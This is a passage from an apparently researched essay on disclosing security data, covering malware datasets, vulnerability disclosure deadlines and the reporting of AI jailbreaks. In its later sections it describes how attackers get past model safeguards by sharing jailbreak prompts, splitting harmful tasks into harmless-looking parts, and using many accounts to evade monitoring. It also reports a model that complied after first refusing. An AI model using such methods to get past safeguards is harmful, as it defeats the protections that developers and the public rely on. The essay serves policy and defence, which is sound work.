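| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The drop from 0.997 to 0.572 exaggerates the difficulty, because the second test contains far less malware. The comparison with new families is fairer. Malware was even rarer in that test, yet the classifier did much better. The ordinary AUC, which doesn't depend on how common malware is, fell from 0.997 to 0.954. This means the chance that the classifier would rank a random malicious file below a random harmless one rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%.

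The challenge set therefore exposed a weakness that a much larger test had hidden.

### Evidence of use by criminals and defenders

No one has measured the harm from these releases or their benefit to working antivirus products. The papers on SOREL-20M and EMBER2024 and Sophos's statements report no criminal use of the data, but they don't describe any search for it either. Criminals who downloaded a public dataset would have no reason to announce it.

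The evidence on benefits comes mostly from research. Joyce and colleagues report that more than 600 papers from over 350 institutions have cited the original EMBER dataset. In a sample they sorted by topic with the help of a language model, about 36% of the papers concerned defence and 18% concerned attacks, while most of the rest were surveys or new datasets. Teachers also use EMBER, in some cases in high schools, so the data has reached many people outside the large security companies. Citations don't measure whether anyone's computer became safer, however, and research on attacks may also help defenders.

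The larger datasets did make some measurements possible. Suppose a company wants a classifier that flags only one harmless file in 100,000. The test portion of EMBER's 2018 version has 100,000 harmless files, so such a classifier would be expected to make one mistake, and a poor classifier could pass by luck. On SOREL-20M's 2,834,441 harmless test files, it would be expected to make about 28. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021), which studies how to detect malware when false positives must be extremely rare, used both datasets for this reason.

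Large antivirus companies probably gained less from the data, since they already had more of their own. The data mainly helped researchers and smaller companies without access to millions of customers' computers.

### Released malware classifiers

Anyone can test files on the trained models offline, without paying or leaving a record. In that respect the models resemble a counter-antivirus service, or an AI filter whose weights are public. But they show how a research model classifies a file, while AVCheck's customers wanted to know whether the products their victims used would detect it. Joyce and colleagues left their models untuned because they meant them as a baseline for comparison.

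Researchers have used public models to study evasion, as EMBER's creators intended from the start. *RS-Del* (2023), a paper on making classifiers resistant to small edits, notes that datasets, detection models and attacks are all more widely available for Windows programs than for other kinds of file. This is consistent with released models encouraging attacks, but researchers would be drawn to Windows anyway because it is an attractive target for real malware. The defence in *RS-Del* also benefited from the same public material. Attack research continues, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) evaluates malware altered to evade detection.

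A public classifier is more useful to criminals if files that evade it also evade commercial products. The challenge set provides only indirect evidence of this, because it tests whether files that evaded commercial products also evade the classifier. Files that had passed every scanner on VirusTotal were also harder for the classifier to detect, so the two share some weaknesses. This is to be expected, because the classifier learned from labels based on antivirus verdicts. But the overlap is far from complete, since the classifier still ranked a challenge file as more suspicious than a harmless one about 95% of the time.

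A malware writer could therefore learn something from a public model but would still need to test against the real products. As long as those tests cost only a few cents a scan, practising on the public model saves very little. It would save more if police closed enough counter-antivirus services to make private testing expensive or risky.

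## The record of software vulnerability disclosure

Sophos and the EMBER2024 team each set their own delay before publishing malware data. Software security has had written rules about such delays for vulnerabilities since at least 2000. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something its maker never meant to allow, such as reading private files or taking control of the computer. A detailed public report shows the program's maker (the vendor) what to fix, but it also shows attackers what to exploit until users have the fix.

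### Who chooses the date

HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes two extreme policies, one of disclosing everything to everyone immediately and one of never disclosing anything. Supporters of secrecy point out that attackers may never find a flaw that nobody mentions. Even CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and vendors, accepts that many vulnerabilities might never lead to an attack. Supporters of full disclosure reply that attackers are also looking for flaws, and that a vendor has little reason to hurry a fix while its customers don't know about the problem.

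Under coordinated disclosure, researchers report a vulnerability to the vendor before making it public. At one time, the vendor usually decided how long they had to wait. The researchers who later formed Google Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, worked this way for over a decade. According to the team's disclosure FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019), vendors took more than six months to fix many of the vulnerabilities and never fixed some. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days, after which it would publish the vulnerability with or without a fix.

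In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, even if no fix existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps that limit and explains that permanent secrecy isn't realistic because researchers who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own, sometimes with a working attack, to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC also rejects a much shorter wait, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet.

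### From report to advisory

A typical case begins when a researcher sends CERT/CC a report and asks for help. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy.

If CERT/CC accepts a report, it contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. The vendor then develops and tests a fix, with CERT/CC's help if necessary. Other companies may have built the flawed component into their own products, so CERT/CC warns them too and, if possible, gets them the fix before the public learns of the flaw.

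The vendor and the researcher see a draft of the advisory a week or two before publication. This public notice describes the flaw and how to fix it or limit the damage. The flaw also gets a number in CVE, a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway.

The embargo's length is negotiable. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. Organisations disagree about whom to tell during the embargo. CERT/CC informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. Google Project Zero normally refuses requests to share details more widely because, in its experience, doing so leads to leaks and slower fixes.

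### Deadlines in the age of AI

| Organisation | Normal deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner, case by case |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for others | 7 days |

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, adopted in 2021, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. Project Zero has changed its rules twice since the middle of 2025.

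In July 2025, the team began announcing each report within about a week of making it, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline. Willis (2025) explains that companies that used someone else's component were often slow to pass on its fixes, and that they would know from an early announcement that a fix was coming. The announcements leave out all technical detail, which Willis says keeps them from serving as a guide for attackers.

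In November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and began to shorten the deadline itself. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI has made attackers more likely to find a flaw during the embargo. AI also lets them work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding the details after the fix is released gives users a "false sense of secrecy". Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

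Vendors objected that an immediate cut would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also worried that companies would fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones, or stop trying to meet deadlines they couldn't manage. Project Zero responded by phasing in the cuts.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced similar cuts to its 90-day limit. Anthropic reports that different parties are finding the same flaws more often as AI improves, although it gives no rate. Unlike Project Zero, it will still wait 30 days after a fix before sharing full technical details, so the two organisations disagree about whether that second delay protects anyone.

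Project Zero's records show that the new deadlines are demanding. As of 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed fix times for 57 flaws reported in 2026. The median was 42 days. Vendors had fixed 36 within 60 days but only 19 within 30, so at the same pace two-thirds of the flaws would have become public before a fix under a 30-day rule. Six more reports had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

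### Do vendors respond to disclosure?

The best-known study of how disclosure affects patching is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues. It used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that published vulnerabilities, to compare how quickly vendors released patches (fixes) before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a vendor without a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

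Nobody assigned flaws to early or late disclosure at random, so those disclosed early may have differed in other ways. Of the 1,927 reports Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures have no comparison group, and other things changed in those years, but they also fit poorly with the idea that vendors fix flaws just as quickly in private.

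### What attackers do with disclosed flaws

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before the public knows about it. Few people therefore notice these attacks at the time. To find past attacks, the researchers took files that security companies had since linked to particular vulnerabilities, and searched historical records from 11 million computers for the first appearance of each file.

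"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously connected to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides can cite these results, because secrecy had failed to protect the victims for most of a year and disclosure then let far more attackers exploit the flaws. However, the number of attacks doesn't measure harm. Zero-day attackers tend to choose their targets, who have no patch to install, while many later attacks fail because the target has already updated. The study also covers only flaws that attackers had found for themselves, so we can't use it to determine how many flaws would have stayed harmless if nobody had published them.

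Attackers have become much faster since then. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw. Its estimate fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023 (*The find-fix asymmetry*, 2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

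The negative figure covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used in secret for months can lower the average a lot. Publication didn't help attackers exploit those flaws, so the figure shouldn't be read as evidence that it does. The trend is a better argument for shorter embargoes than for secrecy.

More recent data do suggest that published information helps attackers. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on research by Google's threat analysts, says that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The analysts attribute the increase mainly to attacks on flaws that were already public, and think that attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and read advisories. Even so, attackers exploited well under 1% of the vulnerabilities disclosed over the eight months, since organisations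 disclosed 10,740 in August alone.

These findings weaken Project Zero's argument, which it was still making in July 2025, that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers. Project Zero reasoned that a typical report covers only one part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find another flaw. That was plausible when building the rest took expert labour. By November 2026, Silvanovich was assuming that attackers might need no time to turn a patch into an attack.

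### Rescorla's objection and the replies

Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, questioned whether researchers should be looking for flaws in the first place. Suppose a researcher leaves a flaw alone. Attackers may find it later and use it in secret. If the researcher reports it instead, attackers will learn about it for certain and use it against everyone who is slow to update. Disclosure reduces harm only if

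p × H(secret) > H(public)

where p is the probability that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, H(secret) is the harm they would then do before anyone noticed, and H(public) is the harm from attacks after disclosure. If p is 10%, secret use has to be more than ten times as harmful as public use.

Rescorla argued that if a program contains a great many flaws, the chance of two people independently finding the same one is probably small. Researchers could still do good by gradually reducing the number of flaws left. But Rescorla found no clear decline over time in how often people reported flaws in several operating systems.

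Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with a longer and cleaner record from one operating system, OpenBSD. Over seven and a half years, 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been in the code since the start of the study, and people reported these old flaws less and less often. The supply of old flaws did shrink, but slowly, since the median one survived at least 2.6 years.

AI has since changed both halves of the argument. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week, which suggests that the supply was larger than manual searching had shown and favours Rescorla. But p no longer depends only on the size of the supply. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which raises p and makes it worse to leave a flaw alone. Anthropic and Silvanovich both shortened their deadlines partly because of this overlap.

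Project Zero also replies that researchers learn more from a report than how to fix one bug. It says published reports have led to better ways of isolating programs and removing whole classes of flaw. Rescorla's flaw-by-flaw comparison leaves out this benefit.

Rescorla doubted that finding and fixing flaws uses up the supply of them, and that doubt applies even more to AI filters, whose errors are practically endless. But p, the probability that attackers would find a particular flaw on their own, matters less for filters, because attackers who can query a filter cheaply can find other errors that work just as well.

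### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake text. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics drew on the same field to argue for release, claiming that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare.

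Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether the comparison is sound. On the attackers' side, they consider what attackers would have learned without the publication, through their own work or from one another. They also consider how much attackers could do with the publication, since some publications contain everything an attacker needs and others are useless without money, equipment or expertise.

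Defenders raise the same questions. They also ask how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what an author releases. A list of forbidden prompts that a named system answered would be useful to someone with almost no skill. An automated judge would mainly help people who can write software to test thousands of requests against it.

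Software vulnerabilities meet these standards well. Vendors can often produce a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves. The standards are a poor fit for physical locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

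Shevlane and Dafoe expect much AI research to resemble the locks, mainly because AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Detection is an imperfect remedy, since attackers can train against the detector. Large technology companies could often have made the defensive discoveries without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing will do more harm than good to security in a significant share of AI cases, though they leave out its wider benefits to science and the economy.

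Their main reason doesn't apply well to boundary benchmarks. Someone who evades a filter exploits an error in a computer system, which the company running it can change centrally. The attacker may well use the AI's answer to exploit a social habit or a biological weakness, but the benchmark doesn't supply that answer.

The argument about detectors fits much better. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" used a detector to screen articles written by Grover, a model that writes fake news. The articles that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Attackers could use a benchmark's automated judge in the same way, as Cutwail's operators did with SpamAssassin. The point about large companies also holds for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can study attacks in their own logs, but not for small developers.

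Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against the common excuse that a paper adds little because others have published, or soon will publish, something similar. If everyone reasons this way, the field publishes a body of work that no one would have chosen to release as a whole. So many open safety datasets already exist that a researcher releasing another can truthfully say it makes little difference. Shevlane and Dafoe would have that researcher ask instead which rule the whole field should follow.

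### How a misplaced boundary differs from a software flaw

Software researchers usually agree on what counts as a vulnerability, but this is harder to decide for filters because every filter makes mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that a report of one spam message getting through is of little use, and that even thousands may only require updating the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter. By that standard, a whole category that a filter misses might be a vulnerability, but a single failed prompt from a benchmark isn't.

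Existing disclosure institutions have struggled to apply their rules to learned filters. Researchers found that Proofpoint's email filter revealed enough about its scores for someone to build a copy of it, and the problem received a CVE number. Other researchers found a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the bypass, but it never received a CVE number.

A programmer can often fix a software flaw exactly. If a program reserves space for 256 characters and an attacker takes control by sending 300, rejecting anything longer than 256 stops the attack without affecting users who stay within the limit. However, Project Zero has seen some patches that were incomplete or created a new vulnerability. Filters are harder to fix exactly, because moving a filter's boundary nearly always changes its decisions on requests that nobody complained about, as happened with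 the OpenAI safeguards that SecureBio tested.

It's also harder to confirm a fix in a filter than in ordinary software. A tester can check patched software by rerunning the original attack, but rerunning a prompt shows only that the filter now blocks that wording, and the developer may have fixed nothing else. To learn whether the filter now separates harmful requests from harmless ones correctly, the tester needs new examples of both. Cattell and colleagues note that outsiders often can't tell which version of a hosted system they are testing.

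A fix to a hosted filter takes effect for every user at once, while ordinary software stays vulnerable until each user installs the patch. Attackers also can't compare the filter's old and new versions line by line, because the company releases neither. They can detect changed verdicts only by sending queries. Waiting for a fix before publishing should therefore protect a hosted filter better than it protects ordinary software, where the patch itself now reveals the flaw.

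That advantage shrinks when several companies' models share a weakness. Software has this problem too, since a flaw in FreeType, a widely used library for displaying text, affects every product that contains it, but one repair to the library can fix them all. Filters from different companies may fail on the same requests without sharing any component. In Young's test, all ten open filters missed most of the harmful requests disguised as corporate business. Each developer would have to retrain its own filter, so an author who published as soon as the fastest developer had finished would expose the others.

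Weaknesses don't always spread like this. The added words that got spam past SpamBayes failed against CRM114. An author therefore has to test several systems to know who a result affects, and there is no catalogue of model components to help.

Downloadable models are the hardest case for a disclosure deadline. A developer can publish a better version but can't withdraw the copies people already have or make them update. People who run such a model on their own computers can often remove its safeguards, so they have little need for a benchmark that helps them evade those safeguards. The people at risk are those who rely on a downloaded filter in their own products. Some of them will never hear that the filter has a weakness, however long the embargo lasts.

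## What attackers of AI models use, and what AI developers disclose

Much of what we know about how spammers and malware writers tested their work comes from a few servers and court cases. AI companies can learn about attackers more directly, because people who misuse a hosted model leave their conversations on the company's computers. Several companies now publish accounts of this misuse, and researchers have studied the websites and chat groups where people trade jailbreaks.

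### Where attackers get their jailbreaks

*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes the jailbreak attempts that Google's threat analysts had seen against its model Gemini as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". According to Computer Weekly, the analysts had seen only a handful of cases, including one in which a state-backed group copied public prompts into Gemini. TechTarget reports that the public prompts failed and that the analysts saw no original or persistent attempts.

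Attackers have since put in more effort, though their methods are still simple. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese group that invented a professional reason for its requests. The May edition reports the same approach by other state-linked groups. It also says that attackers have "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" against the core security of leading models, though Google is partly judging its own product.

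Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian attacker, but the safeguards were less effective when the attacker divided the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. In another case, Claude first refused a request, then complied after further prompting. People developing weapons software also spread their work over many sessions. These attackers could succeed by trying again or asking for less at a time, without knowing where a particular filter's boundary lay.

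Other people collect and share jailbreaks. From early 2023 to 2024, the site JailbreakChat published prompts uploaded by its users. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) explains that users voted for the prompts that worked and could change their votes at any time, so the site ranked jailbreaks by how well they were currently working. Someone looking for a working jailbreak would find that ranking much more useful than a typical benchmark, which contains difficult requests but no method for getting a blocked one answered.

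*Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts on public platforms. They evidently expected developers to read those platforms and block any prompts they found. The study is more than three years old, and jailbreaking practices have probably changed since.

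Criminals can also pay someone else to get around the safeguards. Google's analysts investigated Xanthorox, a service advertised as a custom AI for hacking, and found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini.

Attackers use published security data. Google's analysts saw some experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 software vulnerability cases gathered by a Chinese bug-reporting platform between 2010 and 2016. The attackers used it to make an AI model better at finding flaws in code. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report appears to have collected bug reports from HackerOne to study particular targets. Google also lists a public hacking tool, already used in real attacks, with prompts meant to get past security products based on language models.

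Simple, publicly known techniques can still defeat some leading models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them combined such techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of four leading models.

Nobody traced a real attack to a published safety benchmark in any of these cases. That is only weak evidence that benchmarks are safe to publish, because developers don't seem to have counted where attackers' prompts come from. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It matches 13,873 recorded actions to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, which has no category for how attackers got Claude to help them. The study also includes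 only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail.

A developer could measure whether its filter's miss rate on the type of request a benchmark covers rose after the benchmark was published, provided the developer hadn't changed the filter in the meantime. This would be more informative than searching its logs for the benchmark's prompts and close variants before and after release. Most matches would probably come from researchers running the benchmark, and the search would miss any attacker who had read the prompts and written something different.

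Attackers may gain little by copying prompts from existing benchmarks. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset, and that internet searches and open models without safeguards were enough to solve most existing safety tasks. An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for a question that the model will answer anyway, or one that a weaker model can answer. This argument wouldn't apply to a benchmark of hard tasks that included a named system's failures.

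### Harm spread over many requests

Brown and colleagues set out to measure what attackers gain by dividing up a harmful task. They imagine an attacker with two models: a weak one that answers anything, and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The attacker's gain, which they call misuse uplift, is

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model can already do everything in T, getting past the strong model's safeguards gains the attacker nothing.

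Most existing questions were too easy for this test, so Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidates. They kept only those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and capable models without strong safeguards agreed on. This left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, while dividing the questions into harmless-looking parts raised it to 50.6%. Each attack could use the strong model up to 12 times per question. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for some of the successes, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two methods.

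A boundary benchmark has little bearing on this kind of attack. Each part of a divided request is meant to be clearly allowed, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the boundary is. For the same reason, a filter could classify every boundary pair correctly and still miss the attack.

Brown and colleagues propose that developers track each user's requests and block users whose combined requests suggest misuse, an approach they found promising. Anthropic applies a version of this idea to Fable 5. It requires customer data to be retained for 30 days so that it can study and respond to jailbreaks.

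Attackers can make such monitoring harder by using several accounts. Google's analysts found Chinese groups using public software that combines many AI accounts into one service, and a script that automatically opens and cancels premium accounts. In Anthropic's report, a political hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, mixing malicious requests with those of the keys' owners. Developers therefore have a good reason not to disclose how they link accounts or how much suspicious activity triggers a ban, but publishing boundary pairs wouldn't reveal either.

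### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations for defensive security work, but has much stronger safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95% of early sessions used only Fable's responses, while the rest were partly diverted to an older model. Anthropic told Fortune that some harmless requests might be blocked at first.

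Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards and got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit it. The US government learned of the researchers' report and, on 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

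Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, called the technique a narrow jailbreak and said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It accepted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible for any company. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies would have to stop releasing new ones.

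Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

Anthropic responded by training a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce".

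The fix, a new classifier, also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable harder to use for defensive security. The 99% figure applies to a single technique, and Anthropic gave no comparable figure for related ones.

The Fable case shows that people can disagree completely about how serious a jailbreak is, even when they have seen the same report. It isn't evidence of what happens when someone publishes a jailbreak, because the Amazon report reached the government privately.

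### What Anthropic's lists reveal

After Fable's return, Anthropic published detailed lists of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, developing or debugging malware, hiding malware from antivirus products | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
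| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging ordinary code, fixing known flaws, working out how a piece of malware operates | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Some of these examples are nearly boundary pairs. Analysing malware is benign but debugging it is prohibited, and Fable may help fix a known flaw but not write an exploit for it. Other distinctions depend on facts a filter can't determine from the request's wording alone, such as whether another model could find the same flaw.

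The lists describe T, what the policy forbids, but attackers need to know B, the chance that the system will block a particular request. They learn from the lists that Anthropic intends to block exploit development, which they would have guessed, but not which requests for exploits get past the classifier.

The safety margin makes the lists even less useful to attackers. Anthropic chooses to block some requests that it considers probably harmless, so within the margin T is 0 but B is high. Suppose requests have a risk score from 0 to 1, the policy forbids those above 0.5, and the classifier blocks those above 0.35 (these numbers are invented). An attacker who relies on the policy and writes a request with a score of 0.49 will still be blocked. They must either write a request below 0.35, which is likely to be less useful, or find one that the classifier scores too low. Anthropic says that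 Fable's margin is larger than in any previous launch, but its lists and diagrams don't show where the deployed boundary lies.

Anthropic also uses the margin to classify jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier would normally block but that is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, while a universal one gets many kinds. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable to be minor. Likewise, if a benchmark shows that Fable answered a request inside the margin, attackers gain little, because the answer is probably harmless.

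Publishing the lists helps honest users. A security engineer whose request for help with log analysis is blocked can see that the block is probably a mistake, and report it or rephrase the request. The lists could also tempt attackers to pretend their work is permitted. Anthropic has limited that problem, at least for the high-risk category, by aiming to block everyone for now, so claiming to be an authorised tester shouldn't help.

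### The draft severity scale

Anthropic published the lists with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its combined score on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
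- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the combined score sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it.

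The hypothetical Log4Shell jailbreak mentioned earlier drops to CJS-0 once ordinary scanners can find the flaw, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

Publication affects the fourth axis, discoverability. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore move it to a higher severity level even though the model and the technique haven't changed. But a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability stays at CJS-0 however many people know about it.

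The scale also suggests that most individual results from a boundary benchmark would matter little. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and a prompt that doesn't generalise is similar. The danger would be greater if hundreds of published failures revealed a pattern that readers could turn into a broader technique.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond. A researcher who thinks the company is ignoring a report could therefore publish the technique to raise the report's score and perhaps get a faster fix. Software researchers have long published flaws to force vendors to act, and the scale gives them no reason to stop unless private reports also get a timely response.

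### The dispute over reporting jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that private reports often don't get such a response. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign confidentiality agreements, and the companies grade submissions using criteria the researchers can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them.

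The agreements are also unclear about whether a researcher may tell a second company that its model has the same weakness. This is more serious than the loss of public credit, because attackers who find the weakness independently can use it against both companies.

A company that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a conflict of interest. If it has advertised the model's resistance to jailbreaks, it has an incentive to describe each new one as minor. In the Fable case, the company and the government reached opposite practical conclusions, and no accepted outside body existed to judge between them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

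Other companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Google says it does so because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers reports made through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these channels and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no guarantee of a reply. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defensive techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

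The Fable case gives some support to both sides. Anthropic blocked the reported technique in less than three weeks, so a company can fix a specific jailbreak quickly. But the fix caused more false positives, which may take much longer to reduce. Google's argument is a better reason for not promising a complete fix than for refusing to accept reports.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, asks people to email reports about its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports for fear that a record of a known danger could later help someone sue them. They offer no direct evidence that this is why SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply.

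Both writers are parties to the dispute. Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks himself, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. They still praise the reporting programme that Anthropic set up for cyber jailbreaks of Fable. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish the findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

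The developers have a strong case for some secrecy. A jailbreak report may contain a prompt that works on several models and the dangerous answers it produced. If the researcher publishes the report before a fix, attackers can use the prompt immediately. The answers remain dangerous after the fix, and nobody can take them back. Close variants of the prompt may also still work, so even a description of it published after the fix could help attackers.

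These reasons justify withholding prompts, dangerous answers and perhaps the details of a method. They seem weaker grounds for never disclosing that a fixed jailbreak existed, or for banning researchers from telling another affected company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar compromise, in which confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could tell governments and other developers.

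They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to handle reports. It would grade each jailbreak, alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set an embargo, and later publish how long each company took to fix its model. The idea is based on CERT/CC's work with software vendors.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise an earlier proposal by 34 authors for a similar Disclosure Coordination Center. They also propose legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a standard report form. The form would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and, for flaws in a model's answers, state how often they occur. Frequency matters for filters because a prompt that succeeds once in 200 attempts is a different problem from one that succeeds every time.

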